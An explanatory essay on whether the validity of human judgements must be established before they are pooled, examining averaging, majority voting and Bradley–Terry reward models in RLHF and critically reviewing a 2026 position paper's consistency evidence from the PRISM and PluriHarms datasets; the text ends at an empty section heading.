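# Must measurement validity be established before human judgements are aggregated?

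## What it means to measure, validate and pool human judgements

Aggregating, or pooling, judgements means combining many people's judgements into one result by averaging, voting or fitting a statistical model. Examiners average marks, pollsters turn answers into percentages, and companies that build AI systems train them on the pooled choices of annotators, who are people paid or asked to judge material for training or testing a model. Pooling can make a result more accurate because the accidental errors of many judges tend to cancel. This benefit depends on several conditions, including that the judgements measure the intended thing at all. Psychologists and survey researchers have long asked whether someone must establish this before pooling, and the question has recently become a practical one for AI developers.

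Suppose five people rate the harm of a chatbot's answer to a question about household chemicals on a scale from 0 to 100. Their ratings are 70, 80, 75, 20 and 30, with a mean of 55. Any five numbers have a mean, even house numbers, so being able to calculate one doesn't show what must be true of the ratings for 55 to be a measurement of harm.

### Construct, validity and reliability

A judgement's construct is what it is meant to measure, which here is harm. Nobody can observe harm directly in an answer, so someone has to decide whether it means the severity of the worst outcome, the likelihood that a reader acts on the answer, or perhaps the offence the answer gives. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, separate two steps. The first narrows a broad concept to an explicit definition. The second builds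 the instruments that apply the definition, such as annotation guidelines and scoring rules. Five people who receive only the word "harm" and a scale each have to carry out the first step alone.

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to each rate the harmfulness of 150 requests that a user might send to an AI assistant. Examples fixed both ends of the scale, with a question about today's weather in Seattle at 0 and a question about trafficking children across borders at 100. Because the researchers were studying disagreement, they asked participants to use their own values and judgement between those ends. The average of the 100 ratings is therefore first of all an average of 100 personal views. Treating it as a measurement of harm itself requires the further assumption that each request has a single level of harm which all 100 people were trying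 to estimate.

Validity is the degree to which a judgement or score measures its intended construct, so the same number can be valid for one purpose and poor for another. An average from *PluriHarms* might be a good measure of what American online participants think of a request but a bad measure of the harm the request would cause. Wallach and colleagues therefore want validity re-examined whenever someone uses an instrument in a new context. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) gives a stricter definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. On that definition, even a plausible rating fails to measure a person's view if the person has none, because there is no view to cause the rating.

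Evidence of validity is mostly indirect. The language model that wrote the *PluriHarms* requests aimed each one at a particular level of harm, and people's ratings rose with that level (a rank correlation of 0.59). This is some evidence that the ratings follow harm, but it is weaker than it may look, because two measures can agree when both follow some third thing. *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval* (Thomas, Craswell and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about search engines. A relevance score may match users' clicks, for example, only because both respond to key terms in a page's title. People and language models might likewise both react to alarming vocabulary.

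Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurement gives the same result. In *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, Lee and Harris (2025) stress that the investigator has to choose what counts as a replication. It might be the same rater on another day, another rater, or another set of questions, and the choice changes the reliability estimate. In the classical theory of tests, a person's "true score" is the average over such replications, but that average need not be the true amount of anything. Lee and Harris write that rater bias threatens validity but rarely plays any part in estimates of reliability. An examiner who takes ten marks off every untidy script, for example, is perfectly reliable even though the marks are biased.

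So a measure can be reliable without being valid. Thomas and colleagues add that an unreliable measure cannot be valid. This is true of the score that is finally used, but it needs care when ratings are pooled, because a single rating may be erratic while the mean of a hundred is steady. Pooling can therefore produce reliability that no individual judge had. Whether it can also produce validity depends on the kind of error the judges make.

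### The error of an average

Let t be the true harm of an answer, and let each rater i report

t + b + eᵢ

Here b is a shared error, one that pushes every rater the same way; perhaps they all mistake technical language for danger. The term eᵢ is the rater's own error. It averages zero, has standard deviation s, and is independent of the other raters' errors. The mean of n ratings is then t + b + ē, where ē is the mean of the individual errors, and its squared distance from the truth is

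(b + ē)² = b² + 2bē + ē²

On average the middle term vanishes, because ē averages zero. The last term averages s²/n, because the variance of a mean of n independent errors is the variance of one of them divided by n. This leaves

expected squared error = b² + s²/n

If b = 10 and s = 30, one rater has an expected squared error of 1,000. Five raters reduce it to 100 + 180 = 280, and a hundred raters to 100 + 9 = 109. No number of raters reduces it below 100, so the mean of even a very large panel stays about 10 points off.

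Under the formula, whether it helps more to add raters or to reduce the shared error depends on the size of the pool and of the two kinds of error. With five raters, doubling the panel lowers the expected squared error from 280 to 190, while halving b lowers it only to 205. With a hundred raters, doubling the panel lowers it from 109 to 104.5, while halving b lowers it to 34. An analyst can estimate s from the spread among raters but cannot estimate b from the ratings, because a panel with t = 50 and b = 10 produces exactly the same ratings as a panel with t = 60 and no shared error. The usual standard error of the mean, s/√n, leaves out b. It is only 3 points for the hundred raters, and reporting it alone makes the result look far more certain than it is. To estimate b, the analyst needs something from outside the pool, such as items with known answers or a different kind of measurement.

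How much the shared bias b matters depends on how the ratings are used. If raters overstate the harm of every answer by the same 10 points, the ranking of the answers is unaffected because the error cancels in each comparison. But a rule that blocks every answer rated above 60 will wrongly block those whose true harm is between 50 and 60.

What counts as error depends on the construct. *Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement* (2014), a chapter of the American Educational Research Association (AERA) testing standards, treats differences between qualified raters as a source of error. Li and colleagues treat differences between annotators as information about people's values. These treatments need not conflict. If the construct is the average opinion in a population, then t is that average, and eᵢ is the difference between one person's opinion and the average. The formula still holds,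 although eᵢ no longer represents a mistake.

A harder problem arises when there is no single t. Suppose that, of the five raters, the three who gave 70, 80 and 75 were judging how bad things would be if a reader followed the answer, while the two who gave 20 and 30 were judging how likely it was that anyone would. The group means are 75 and 25, and the overall mean of 55 describes neither severity nor likelihood. If two people had judged severity and three had judged likelihood, with the same group means, the overall mean would have been 45 for the same answer.

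Psychometricians, who study the measurement of mental traits, call it measurement invariance when a question measures the same construct in every group that answers it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, show how this can fail with the word "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. They point out that consistency checks will not catch this. An annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" can give the same rating every time. Finding the difference takes other methods, such as interviewing annotators about how they understood the question or testing statistically whether it works differently across groups.

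### Votes

Judgements can also be pooled by majority vote instead of averaging, for example by asking each judge whether the answer is harmful, yes or no. The classic result on majority voting is the 1785 jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out a version with two options, one of them correct. This version assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right grows with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. With 101 voters who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time.

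The effect is just as strong in reverse. If each of the 101 voters is right 45% of the time, the majority is right only 16% of the time, and with 1,001 such voters it is right less than once in a thousand votes. Adding voters therefore makes the majority much less accurate than a single voter, whereas in the model of averages above, extra raters could fail to reduce the expected error but could not increase it.

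A secret ballot also doesn't guarantee independence. It stops voters from influencing each other, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that their votes will still be correlated if they share evidence, concepts or circumstances. Suppose that nine questions in ten are straightforward, and each voter gets them right 60% of the time, while the tenth is misleading and each voter gets it right only 30% of the time. Overall, each voter is right 57% of the time, which is above one half. Yet a very large group will be right on nearly all the straightforward questions and wrong on nearly all the misleading ones, so its accuracy approaches 90% rather than 100%. The misleading questions limit the accuracy of the vote, just as b limits the accuracy of the average.

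All of this assumes a correct answer that does not depend on the vote. The theorem does not apply to questions without one, and some would say that whether a joke is in bad taste is such a question. A majority vote may still be a fair way to settle the matter, but then it has to be justified by its fairness rather than its accuracy.

### How RLHF pools choices

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a way of training a model to produce outputs that people are predicted to prefer. In its standard form it has three steps:

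1. Annotators see a request with two candidate answers and choose the better one.
2. Developers fit a reward model to the pooled choices. This is a second model, which takes a request and an answer and returns a number, the reward.
3. Developers train the language model to give answers that earn a high reward.

After the second step, the reward model replaces the annotators, and whatever it has learned from their choices, good or bad, affects the third step.

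The usual link between choices and rewards is the Bradley–Terry model. If answer A has reward r(A) and answer B has reward r(B), then

P(annotator chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal rewards give A a 50% probability of being chosen. A difference of 1 in A's favour gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Fitting the model means searching for the rewards that make the annotators' choices most probable. The probabilities depend only on the differences between rewards, so adding 5 to every reward would not change them.

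In this basic form, the model has one reward function for everybody, so it places all answers to a request on a single shared scale and treats disagreement between annotators as chance. Suppose that 100 annotators each choose once between A and B, and 73 choose A. The fitted difference in reward is about 1. Every annotator might lean mildly towards A and choose it about 73 times in 100. Or 73 might firmly prefer A while 27 just as firmly prefer B. Or all 100 might have clicked on whichever answer was on the left, where A appeared 73 times. In that last case, the result is a measurement artifact, meaning that a fault in the task produced it, and it reflects no preference between A and B. The fitted reward is the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, a developer would have to ask the same people again or swap the positions of the answers.

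Even valid choices may not fit on one scale. *Aggregation*, a chapter of an online Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, describes the Condorcet paradox, in which majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose one annotator ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two out of three then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three answers the same reward and predicts an even split for every pair, although every pair divides two to one. All three annotators may hold firm and genuine preferences, so no check on them individually would reveal the problem, which arises only when their choices are pooled.

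According to the same chapter, a choice need not express a preference, since people also choose from habit or when they are tired. Ghafouri and colleagues identify three assumptions built into RLHF: that people have preferences about the answers, that the annotation task captures those preferences, and that aggregation recovers the true signal when annotators disagree. Other researchers had already challenged the third, arguing that disagreement can reflect a real difference in values. Ghafouri and colleagues focus on the first two.

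### The priority claim

Their doubts lead to the priority claim that the validity of the inputs must be established before they are aggregated. Ghafouri and colleagues call validity "logically prior" to aggregation, but they also write that it should "precede or accompany" work on what to do with the data. "Before" may thus mean earlier in time, prior in logic, or first to receive money and effort.

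Wallach and colleagues count the aggregation procedure as a measurement instrument, like the guidelines that annotators follow. If they are right, some scores do not exist until judgements are pooled, so nobody can check their validity beforehand. The choice of procedure can also affect the results. Thomas and colleagues report that in experiments comparing two versions of Microsoft's search engine Bing, results differed by 20% depending on whether analysts aggregated the data by interaction, by session or by person. They think unreliable sampling is the most likely cause, but they also suggest that a concept that makes sense for a single query may change or lose its meaning when applied to a whole conversation.

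## The argument that validity comes before aggregation in model training

The claim that validity must be established before judgements are aggregated comes from a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The paper has two versions, which make the same case under different titles. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) object that developers have put enormous effort into reward models and training algorithms but have seldom asked whether annotators' choices express preferences at all.

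### The steps of the argument

Of the three assumptions that they find in RLHF, other researchers had already disputed the third, that pooling recovers the true signal when annotators disagree. The researchers behind *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found annotators preferring opposite answers in about 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in another, leaving out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. Researchers on pluralism, who want AI systems to reflect more than one set of values, respond by fitting several reward models, or even one for each user. Ghafouri and colleagues think this skips a question, because a personal reward model is only useful if the person has a stable preference to model. Their own argument concerns the first two assumptions, that annotators have preferences and that the task captures them, and runs roughly like this:

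1. People often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or put an opinion together on the spot.
2. Annotators face questions of this kind, so some of their answers express no settled preference.
3. Pooling methods treat every answer as a preference plus some noise.
4. No pooling method can recover a preference that was never there.
5. Developers should therefore find out which answers express preferences before they work on how to pool them.

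The first step rests on six decades of research on surveys and decision-making. Recent evidence for the second comes from *Aligning to Illusions*, in which Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's stated preferences between texts. The participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. They may have had little preference to begin with, but they may also have forgotten a real one or held it too weakly to notice the change.

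The third step is a fair description of common practice. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), for instance, assumes that each annotator has a hidden utility for every possible answer, a number for how much they value it, and that their choices vary because of random disturbances. The model has no way to represent an annotator who lacks such a utility.

The fourth step is true of a single annotator, but a group in which many people have no preference may still contain some who have one. To get from the fourth step to the fifth, we need to know how many answers reflect no preference and whether they distort the rest. Ghafouri and colleagues leave both questions open. They also grant that RLHF's assumptions hold reasonably well when annotators share an understanding of what they are judging, have stable views about it, and use an interface that does not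 distort their answers.

### Four kinds of answer

To replace the idea that every answer is a noisy preference, the paper sorts answers into four kinds.

| Kind of answer | How it arises | Usual sign | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference but has to answer | Answers change when the same question returns | Leave out or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a preference on the spot from whatever stands out | Answers change with the wording | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
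| Measurement artifact | The task goes wrong, for example because the annotator misreads the scale | Illogical answers to clear cases, or groups that read the question differently | Repair the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real attitude, though perhaps an unsettled one | Answers hold up across times and wordings | Train on it and allow for real disagreement |

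Few people are likely to have a view on how good "Hi there!" is as a reply to "Hello", so ratings of it are likely to be non-attitudes. Ratings of a neutral answer about whether a controversial musician is a good role model may be constructed preferences, because the same rater could find the answer balanced one day and evasive the next. A high rating for an answer that only repeats the user's question suggests an artifact.

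Sorting annotators' disagreements by cause matters because the remedies differ. If two groups of annotators disagree about values, a developer might offer them different models. If they share values but interpret "helpful" differently, the developer should rewrite the instructions.

The kinds are less distinct than they appear in the table, and Ghafouri and colleagues say that classifying an answer takes judgement. For example, they count different readings of "helpful" as a measurement artifact, yet they also write that such answers reflect genuine preferences about a different construct. Constructed preferences are even harder to classify. The paper draws on the political scientist John Zaller, who thought that people hold a mixture of considerations and answer from whichever comes to mind. Suppose an annotator thinks of accuracy 70% of the time and chooses A, and otherwise thinks of tone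 and chooses B. No single choice is firm, but the annotator's 70% tendency may be stable, and a Bradley–Terry model estimates this kind of tendency. Pooling such choices could be sensible, provided that the task brings accuracy and tone to mind about as often as real use does.

### The consistency tests

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests, based on the principle that a genuine preference should stay the same under changes that make no difference to the question. The first repeats an item later, and the second rewords it. The third swaps the order of the answers, to catch annotators who settle for the first acceptable one. The fourth checks whether an annotator's answers to related items fit together, as they should if the person has a coherent position. When annotators choose between two answers, the score on the first three tests is the share of choices that match, and random choices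 would score about 50%. For ratings out of 100, the researchers suggest counting two ratings as a match if they are within, say, 15 points of each other.

An annotator who always clicks on the left-hand answer will match every earlier choice, and so score 100%, when the same items come back in the same layout. The score drops to zero when the answers swap places, so a developer can't rely on just one of these checks.

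An annotator who reads "helpful" as "informative", when the developer means "comforting to someone in distress", can pass all four tests. This annotator prefers the more factual response today and next week. Rewording the question as "Does this response assist the user effectively?", which the paper offers as equivalent, needn't change that reading, and swapping the responses doesn't change it either. The annotator looks for information on related items too, so the judgements are consistent. The tests compare the annotator's judgements only with one another, so they miss a misunderstanding that affects all of them equally.

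A failed test is ambiguous too. The paper gives "Rate the harmfulness of this prompt" and "How dangerous is this prompt?" as another equivalent pair, but a request for a cruel joke about a grieving colleague could be harmful without being dangerous. A careful annotator might well give it different ratings on the two questions.

A deeper difficulty is that a mild preference under the Bradley–Terry model would look much like a non-attitude in the formal model of Ghafouri and colleagues. They expect an annotator who has a preference to give matching answers with a probability close to 1. Under Bradley–Terry, an annotator for whom A is worth 1 more than B chooses A 73% of the time, and so gives the same answer twice only 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²).

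### What a 60/40 split can hide

Suppose that annotators each choose once between answers A and B, and 60% choose A. At least three different populations could produce this result.

| Population | Share choosing A | Chance that two different annotators disagree | Chance that one annotator changes answer when asked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% firmly prefer A, 40% firmly prefer B | 60% | 48% | 0% |
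| 20% firmly prefer A, 80% toss a coin | 60% | 48% | 40% |
| Everyone leans towards A and chooses it 60% of the time | 60% | 48% | 48% |

In both populations, 60% of people choose A over B. In the first, 60% prefer A and 40% prefer B, so everyone repeats their answer when asked again. In the second, 20% prefer A and the other 80% have no preference and choose at random. When they are asked again, the 20% and half of the others repeat their answers, which makes 60% in total. A developer who gives everyone A would disappoint 40% of the first population, so it may be worth offering two versions of the model. In the second population, A would please everyone who has a preference.

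Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a general version of this result. In their model, each annotator prefers A, prefers B or has no strict preference, and those with no strict preference pick either option with equal probability when forced to choose. An analyst who has one anonymous choice from each annotator can learn how far A leads overall, but not how much of the disagreement is stable or how many annotators had no preference, however many choices are collected. Asking the same annotators twice reveals the stable part. If each annotator's average choice is scored from −1 (always B) to +1 (always A), the variance of these averages is twice the gap between the last two columns of the table. This variance is 0.96 for the first population, 0.16 for the second and 0 for the third.

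Some populations give the same results even when the question is repeated. Suppose half of the annotators choose A 80% of the time and the other half choose it 40% of the time. A gets 60% of the choices and 60% of people repeat their answer, just as in the population where most people toss a coin, but here everyone has a preference. A "no preference" button could distinguish the two populations, since the people tossing a coin should press it. Saravanan and colleagues prove that repeated questions and such a button together recover the lead, the stable disagreement and the share of people without a preference.

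However, they tested this only on simulated data, and real annotators may remember their first answer or press the button to save effort. As they point out, stable disagreement can also come from different readings of the task. Even the two methods together therefore wouldn't detect the annotator who misreads "helpful".

Results from repeated judgements can be hard to interpret. In a small test for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 10 people chose between pairs of answers and repeated the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%), but in only 17 of the 29 (59%) where their first preference had been slight. Random choice would explain the lower figure, but so would mild preferences, which the Bradley–Terry model represents as choosing one answer only slightly more often than the other.

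### What research on aggregation takes as given

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) survey its use in AI training in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. They start from the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers one answer to another and treat annotators' choices as samples of it. They therefore take the first two assumptions of RLHF for granted.

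Much of the survey concerns how judgements are aggregated. For example, given unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score, fitting a Bradley–Terry model to pooled choices ranks answers in the same way as the Borda rule, an eighteenth-century voting method. An answer's Borda score is the probability that annotators prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, or 70% on average, so B receives the highest reward although most annotators prefer A to B. Suppose also that C is a clumsier copy of B. Without C, A would have won by 60 to 40, so adding a near-duplicate changed the winner. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close copies.

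Ghafouri and colleagues also report a failure that no check on annotators could prevent. A practical reward model scores answers from a limited set of features and has to fit all comparisons with the same parameters, so it can rank one answer below another even when every annotator prefers the first. If unanimous and genuine preferences can still produce the wrong ranking, work on aggregation can hardly be postponed until the inputs have been validated, even though they suggest that the field may have its priorities inverted.

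Researchers who disagree about pooling also assume that preferences exist. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, doubt that RLHF satisfies users even on average when their preferences differ. In reply, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, defend a version of RLHF that limits the size of rewards. Both sides judge a method by users' average utility, which is defined only if each user has a utility.

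Some of this research nevertheless requires the same data as the validity argument. According to Halpern and colleagues, one comparison per annotator cannot distinguish a population in which everyone is indifferent from one that is evenly split between strong opposing preferences, while two comparisons per annotator can, under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured. Their aim is to find answers with broad appeal, and by an indifferent annotator they mean someone who values both answers equally and so chooses at random. Someone who has never considered whether a chatbot should refuse medical questions may also choose at random, but might care a great deal after falling ill.

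### Objections and replies

One objection is that better statistical models could deal with invalid answers during pooling. Ghafouri and colleagues are sympathetic, but reply that the errors are systematic and that behavioural science is needed to identify which patterns to model. Existing methods already deal with some invalid answers this way. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes models that give each annotator a coefficient. An annotator with a coefficient of zero chooses at random and has no influence on the scores, while one with a negative coefficient reverses the shared ranking. The analyst finds the uninformative annotators while fitting the model, without a separate check beforehand.

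But if the analyst flips the sign of every coefficient and every score, the predicted choices stay the same, so the analyst cannot tell from the choices alone which end of the scale is good. *MiCRo* (2025) uses a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, one for each hidden subpopulation. This might separate annotators who read "helpful" in two ways, but the analyst could not tell from the fit alone whether they differ in how they read the word or in what they value. The reply therefore holds for shared errors and misunderstandings, but is much weaker for plain noise.

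The objection that errors average out depends on the kind of error. In an experiment for *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), random noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 preference labels, and the relationship under study persisted, though the researchers suspect that noisy labels require more data. However, they drew the noise from a Bradley–Terry model, so it was the kind that reward models are designed to handle. Non-attitudes may behave like this noise. If 20% of annotators firmly prefer A and the rest choose at random, A wins a majority in about 98% of panels of 101 people. But if the rest always click on the left and A is always on the right, A gets 20% of the choices however large the panel is. Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent annotators in the *PluriHarms* data gave lower harm ratings, which is some evidence that inconsistent answers don't simply cancel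 out. But they say it is still an open question whether filtering or reweighting annotators produces a better reward model, and until that is shown, the practical case for checking validity first is incomplete.

On cost, the paper offers three tiers of checks.

| Tier | Main checks | Stated extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repeat 5–8% of each annotator's items | 5–10% |
| 2 | Also reword 10–15% of items | 15–25% |
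| 3 | Repeat 20–30% of items after a week or two, vary wording and order, compare groups, interview 10–20 annotators | 50% or more |

For a job of 10,000 annotations at $0.50 each, repeating 5% of them adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. The example for the second tier comes to only 7–10%, well below the stated range. The real cost is probably higher, because the example allows only two to four hours for writing 1,000 reworded items, or 7 to 14 seconds each.

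The larger problem is that the cheap checks detect too little. The paper recommends at least 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator, but an annotator who answered by tossing a coin would give the same answer both times on 12 or more of 20 items about a quarter of the time. Only the third tier can detect annotators who read the question differently. Spending 5% more therefore provides some evidence of reliability but falls well short of establishing validity.

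Constant inattention is unlikely to explain the annotators' inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the *PluriHarms* researchers had excluded people who failed attention checks, and that the remaining annotators handled clear cases well but still gave very different ratings to reworded requests. Their attention could still have lapsed on individual items. Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that the inconsistency varied with content, with greetings producing non-attitudes and questions about values producing constructed preferences. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because they considered the type of content when deciding which label to apply. Even if some ratings were inattentive, those ratings would not express preferences either, so inattention affects the remedy more than the main argument.

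Another objection is that human feedback is becoming less central because developers now train reasoning models on tasks with checkable answers. The paper replies that human judgement is still essential on contested matters, including safety and personalisation, and that language models acting as judges inherit the problems of the human data used to validate them. The point about language models is sound within its limits. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) makes the related point that coders can agree and all be measuring the wrong thing, so a close match between a language model and human annotators does not show that either is valid. Still, the argument now applies to a smaller share of training than it would have a few years ago.

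Finally, models trained with RLHF work well in practice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the invalid answers may be harmless in ordinary use, that models may learn well despite them, or that evaluations may share the training data's faults. They do not test which explanation is right. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025) offers a different one. It proves that RLHF respects majority preferences under assumptions it describes as plausible. The proof concerns how well RLHF follows the choices it receives, so it leaves open whether the option most people choose is also the one most people prefer.

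### Before, or at the same time

In the conference abstract, Ghafouri and colleagues insist that validity is logically prior to aggregation, although both versions of the paper also contain the milder demand that work on validity at least "accompany" later work. Logical priority here means that conclusions drawn from aggregated judgements depend on the validity of those judgements. A developer can count that 60% of annotators chose A, but the conclusion that 60% prefer A assumes that their choices express preferences. It depends on that assumption whether the developer checks it before or after counting, so logical priority doesn't settle which to do first.

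Some of the proposed checks cannot strictly come before pooling. In the second tier, two groups of annotators see different wordings of an item and the analyst compares their ratings, so no single annotator's answers would reveal the effect of the wording. The paper's consistency score for an item is also an average over annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend applying their tests to existing datasets, and repeating the cycle of collecting answers, checking them and revising the questions. Under the milder demand, a developer may pool first and check afterwards, as long as the results of the checks can still change the reward model.

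## Whether annotators give the same judgement twice

The most direct way to find out whether an annotator has a settled preference is to ask the same question again later. Developers rarely do this, and the most widely used preference datasets lack repeated items. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore searched two other datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for cases where one person had rated the same thing twice, or had rated two things so similar that the ratings should agree. Neither dataset was designed for this, so many of the results are hard to interpret.

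### Repeated answers in PRISM

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to hold conversations with 21 language models. A participant typed an opening message, and up to four models answered it on the same screen. The participant scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 but did not display the number. The model with the highest score then continued the conversation, giving two answers at every turn for the participant to score.

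Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of scores that one person had given after near-identical messages, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. Of the 683 pairs they found, 136 (20%) were inconsistent. The two messages were identical in 135 of these, but only 65 pairs also had identical answers, and in only 44 of those 65 both answers came from the same model. So in more than half of the 136 pairs, the participant was scoring two different answers and could like one more than the other without being inconsistent.

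The 44 cases with the same message, answer and model are better evidence. Their scores differed by 35 points on average. One participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 89 and 15 to the same accurate answer about burying a geocache, a container hidden for a treasure hunt. The researchers sorted the cases by hand into 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 measurement artifacts and 1 genuine but unsettled preference. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges were labelled non-attitudes, unsurprisingly, because the type of content counted towards the label.

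We can't estimate how common non-attitudes are from these 44 cases, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for being inconsistent. The 25 non-attitudes make up 57% of the selected cases, not 57% of all ratings. To work out how often people contradicted themselves, we would also need to know how many identical answers received similar scores, which the researchers do not report. If there were 44 such answers, people contradicted themselves half of the time; if there were 400, they did so about a tenth of the time. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot estimate base rates.

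Some of the cases may also have simpler explanations in PRISM's design. Kirk and colleagues report a spike of scores at exactly 50, from participants who did not move the slider. Four of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri and colleagues describe include a 50. One is the greeting, and another is a reply to a thank-you message, which one participant scored 100 and 50. The reply mentions advice about investing money, so it must come from the middle of a conversation, where both answers on the screen came from the same model. The model is unlikely to have written the same reply in two separate conversations. It more probably produced the same text twice on one screen, and the participant moved only one slider. The different scores would then reflect a measurement artifact rather than a non-attitude, and would not test stability over time.

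The other answers on the screen may have influenced the scores too. Someone could reasonably give a plain greeting 100 when the three answers beside it are worse, and 10 when they are better. The scores also determined which model the participant talked to next, and Kirk and colleagues cannot rule out that some people chose a bad model because it was more interesting.

In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues check whether the result depends on how similar the two messages have to be. They report that between 54% and 55% of pairs are inconsistent at every similarity threshold from 0.60 to 1.00, where 1.00 means identical. This is nearly three times the 20% in the main analysis. The appendix also counts 43,933 pairs at the main threshold of 0.90, whereas the main analysis counts 683. PRISM contains 8,011 opening messages with about 30,000 scored answers, which form between 42,000 and 44,000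 pairs of answers to the same message on the same screen. The close match with the appendix's count suggests that the appendix mostly compares answers that participants saw side by side. A gap of 15 points between two such answers is a preference rather than an inconsistency, and preferences are what Kirk and colleagues set out to collect.

This would also explain why the threshold makes so little difference, since both answers in such a pair respond to the same message. (The count does drop to 26,582 at exactly 1.00, perhaps because rounding errors put many identical messages just below it.)

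Two figures in the main results also seem to come from the larger pool. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs, and the average gap across all pairs was 23.7 points. That average is hard to reconcile with only 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683. Scores in the 547 consistent pairs can differ by at most 14 points, so scores in the other 136 would have to differ by more than 60 points on average, whereas those in the 44 that the researchers examined differed by 35. If both figures do come from the larger pool, the claim that a typical PRISM annotator gives conflicting scores more than half of the time has little support.

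### Similar requests in PluriHarms

Annotators saw each request only once in PluriHarms, the dataset Li and colleagues collected, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of requests with similar wording. They found seven such pairs, which gave them 673 pairs of ratings. They considered three of the request pairs equivalent and expected matching ratings. In each of the other four, they expected one request to get a higher rating, for example because it concerned younger children or asked for more graphic detail. A single researcher made these decisions.

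On the three equivalent pairs, 47 of the 281 pairs of ratings (16.7%) were more than 30 points apart.

| Subject | Difference between the requests | Mean ratings | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | Senior executives in general, or the current chief executive | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | How a security researcher would do it without exploiting them, or detailed steps for someone studying penetration testing | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
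| Tampering with a nuclear reactor | Overriding boron controls and ignoring alarms, or maximising power and suppressing automatic shutdown | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

The last two pairs account for 42 of the 47 large gaps, so the overall figure depends heavily on which pairs were in the dataset. It's also doubtful that the two requests in each of these pairs are equivalent. Annotators rated the first reactor request 15 points higher on average, perhaps because it sounds like sabotage while the second sounds like a reckless attempt to produce more power. It's harder to explain this way why one annotator rated them 100 and 0. One version of the app request rules out exploiting the weaknesses and the other asks for detailed steps, and an annotator could reasonably care about either.

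Ghafouri and colleagues argue that when two requests are equivalent, the wording must cause any difference in ratings. That would follow only if people always gave the same rating to the same wording. Someone who rated the app requests 93 and 12 might have given ratings just as far apart if the first request had appeared twice. Researchers would have to repeat some requests unchanged, then compare how often ratings differ for repeated and reworded requests, to separate the effect of wording from ordinary unreliability.

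The paper's broader figure for PluriHarms has a different problem, which is that it counts some ratings as inconsistent that the appendix counts as consistent. The figure is 240 of 673 pairs of ratings (35.7%), and it covers every pair at least 15 points apart, even for the four pairs of requests where the researchers expected a difference. Under the rule in the appendix, an annotator is consistent on one of those four if they rate the worse request more than 15 points higher. Annotators did this 106 times, which accounts for 44% of the 240.

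Ghafouri and colleagues themselves classify only 78 cases, or 11.6%, as strongly inconsistent. These are the 47 large gaps on equivalent requests and 31 cases in which an annotator rated the worse request more than 15 points lower. In one of the 31, an annotator gave 100 to a description of children tormenting a stray cat and 6 to a more graphic version of the same scene. Misreading or a slip of the slider could explain this just as well as a missing opinion, and the researchers say they cannot rule out confusion about the scale.

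They also ran a small survey in which 15 people rated two pairs of reworded requests. The results are hard to reconcile, because the average rating shifted by 17.7 points between wordings, but only two participants (about 13%) moved by 15 points or more.

### What the inconsistency ratio measures

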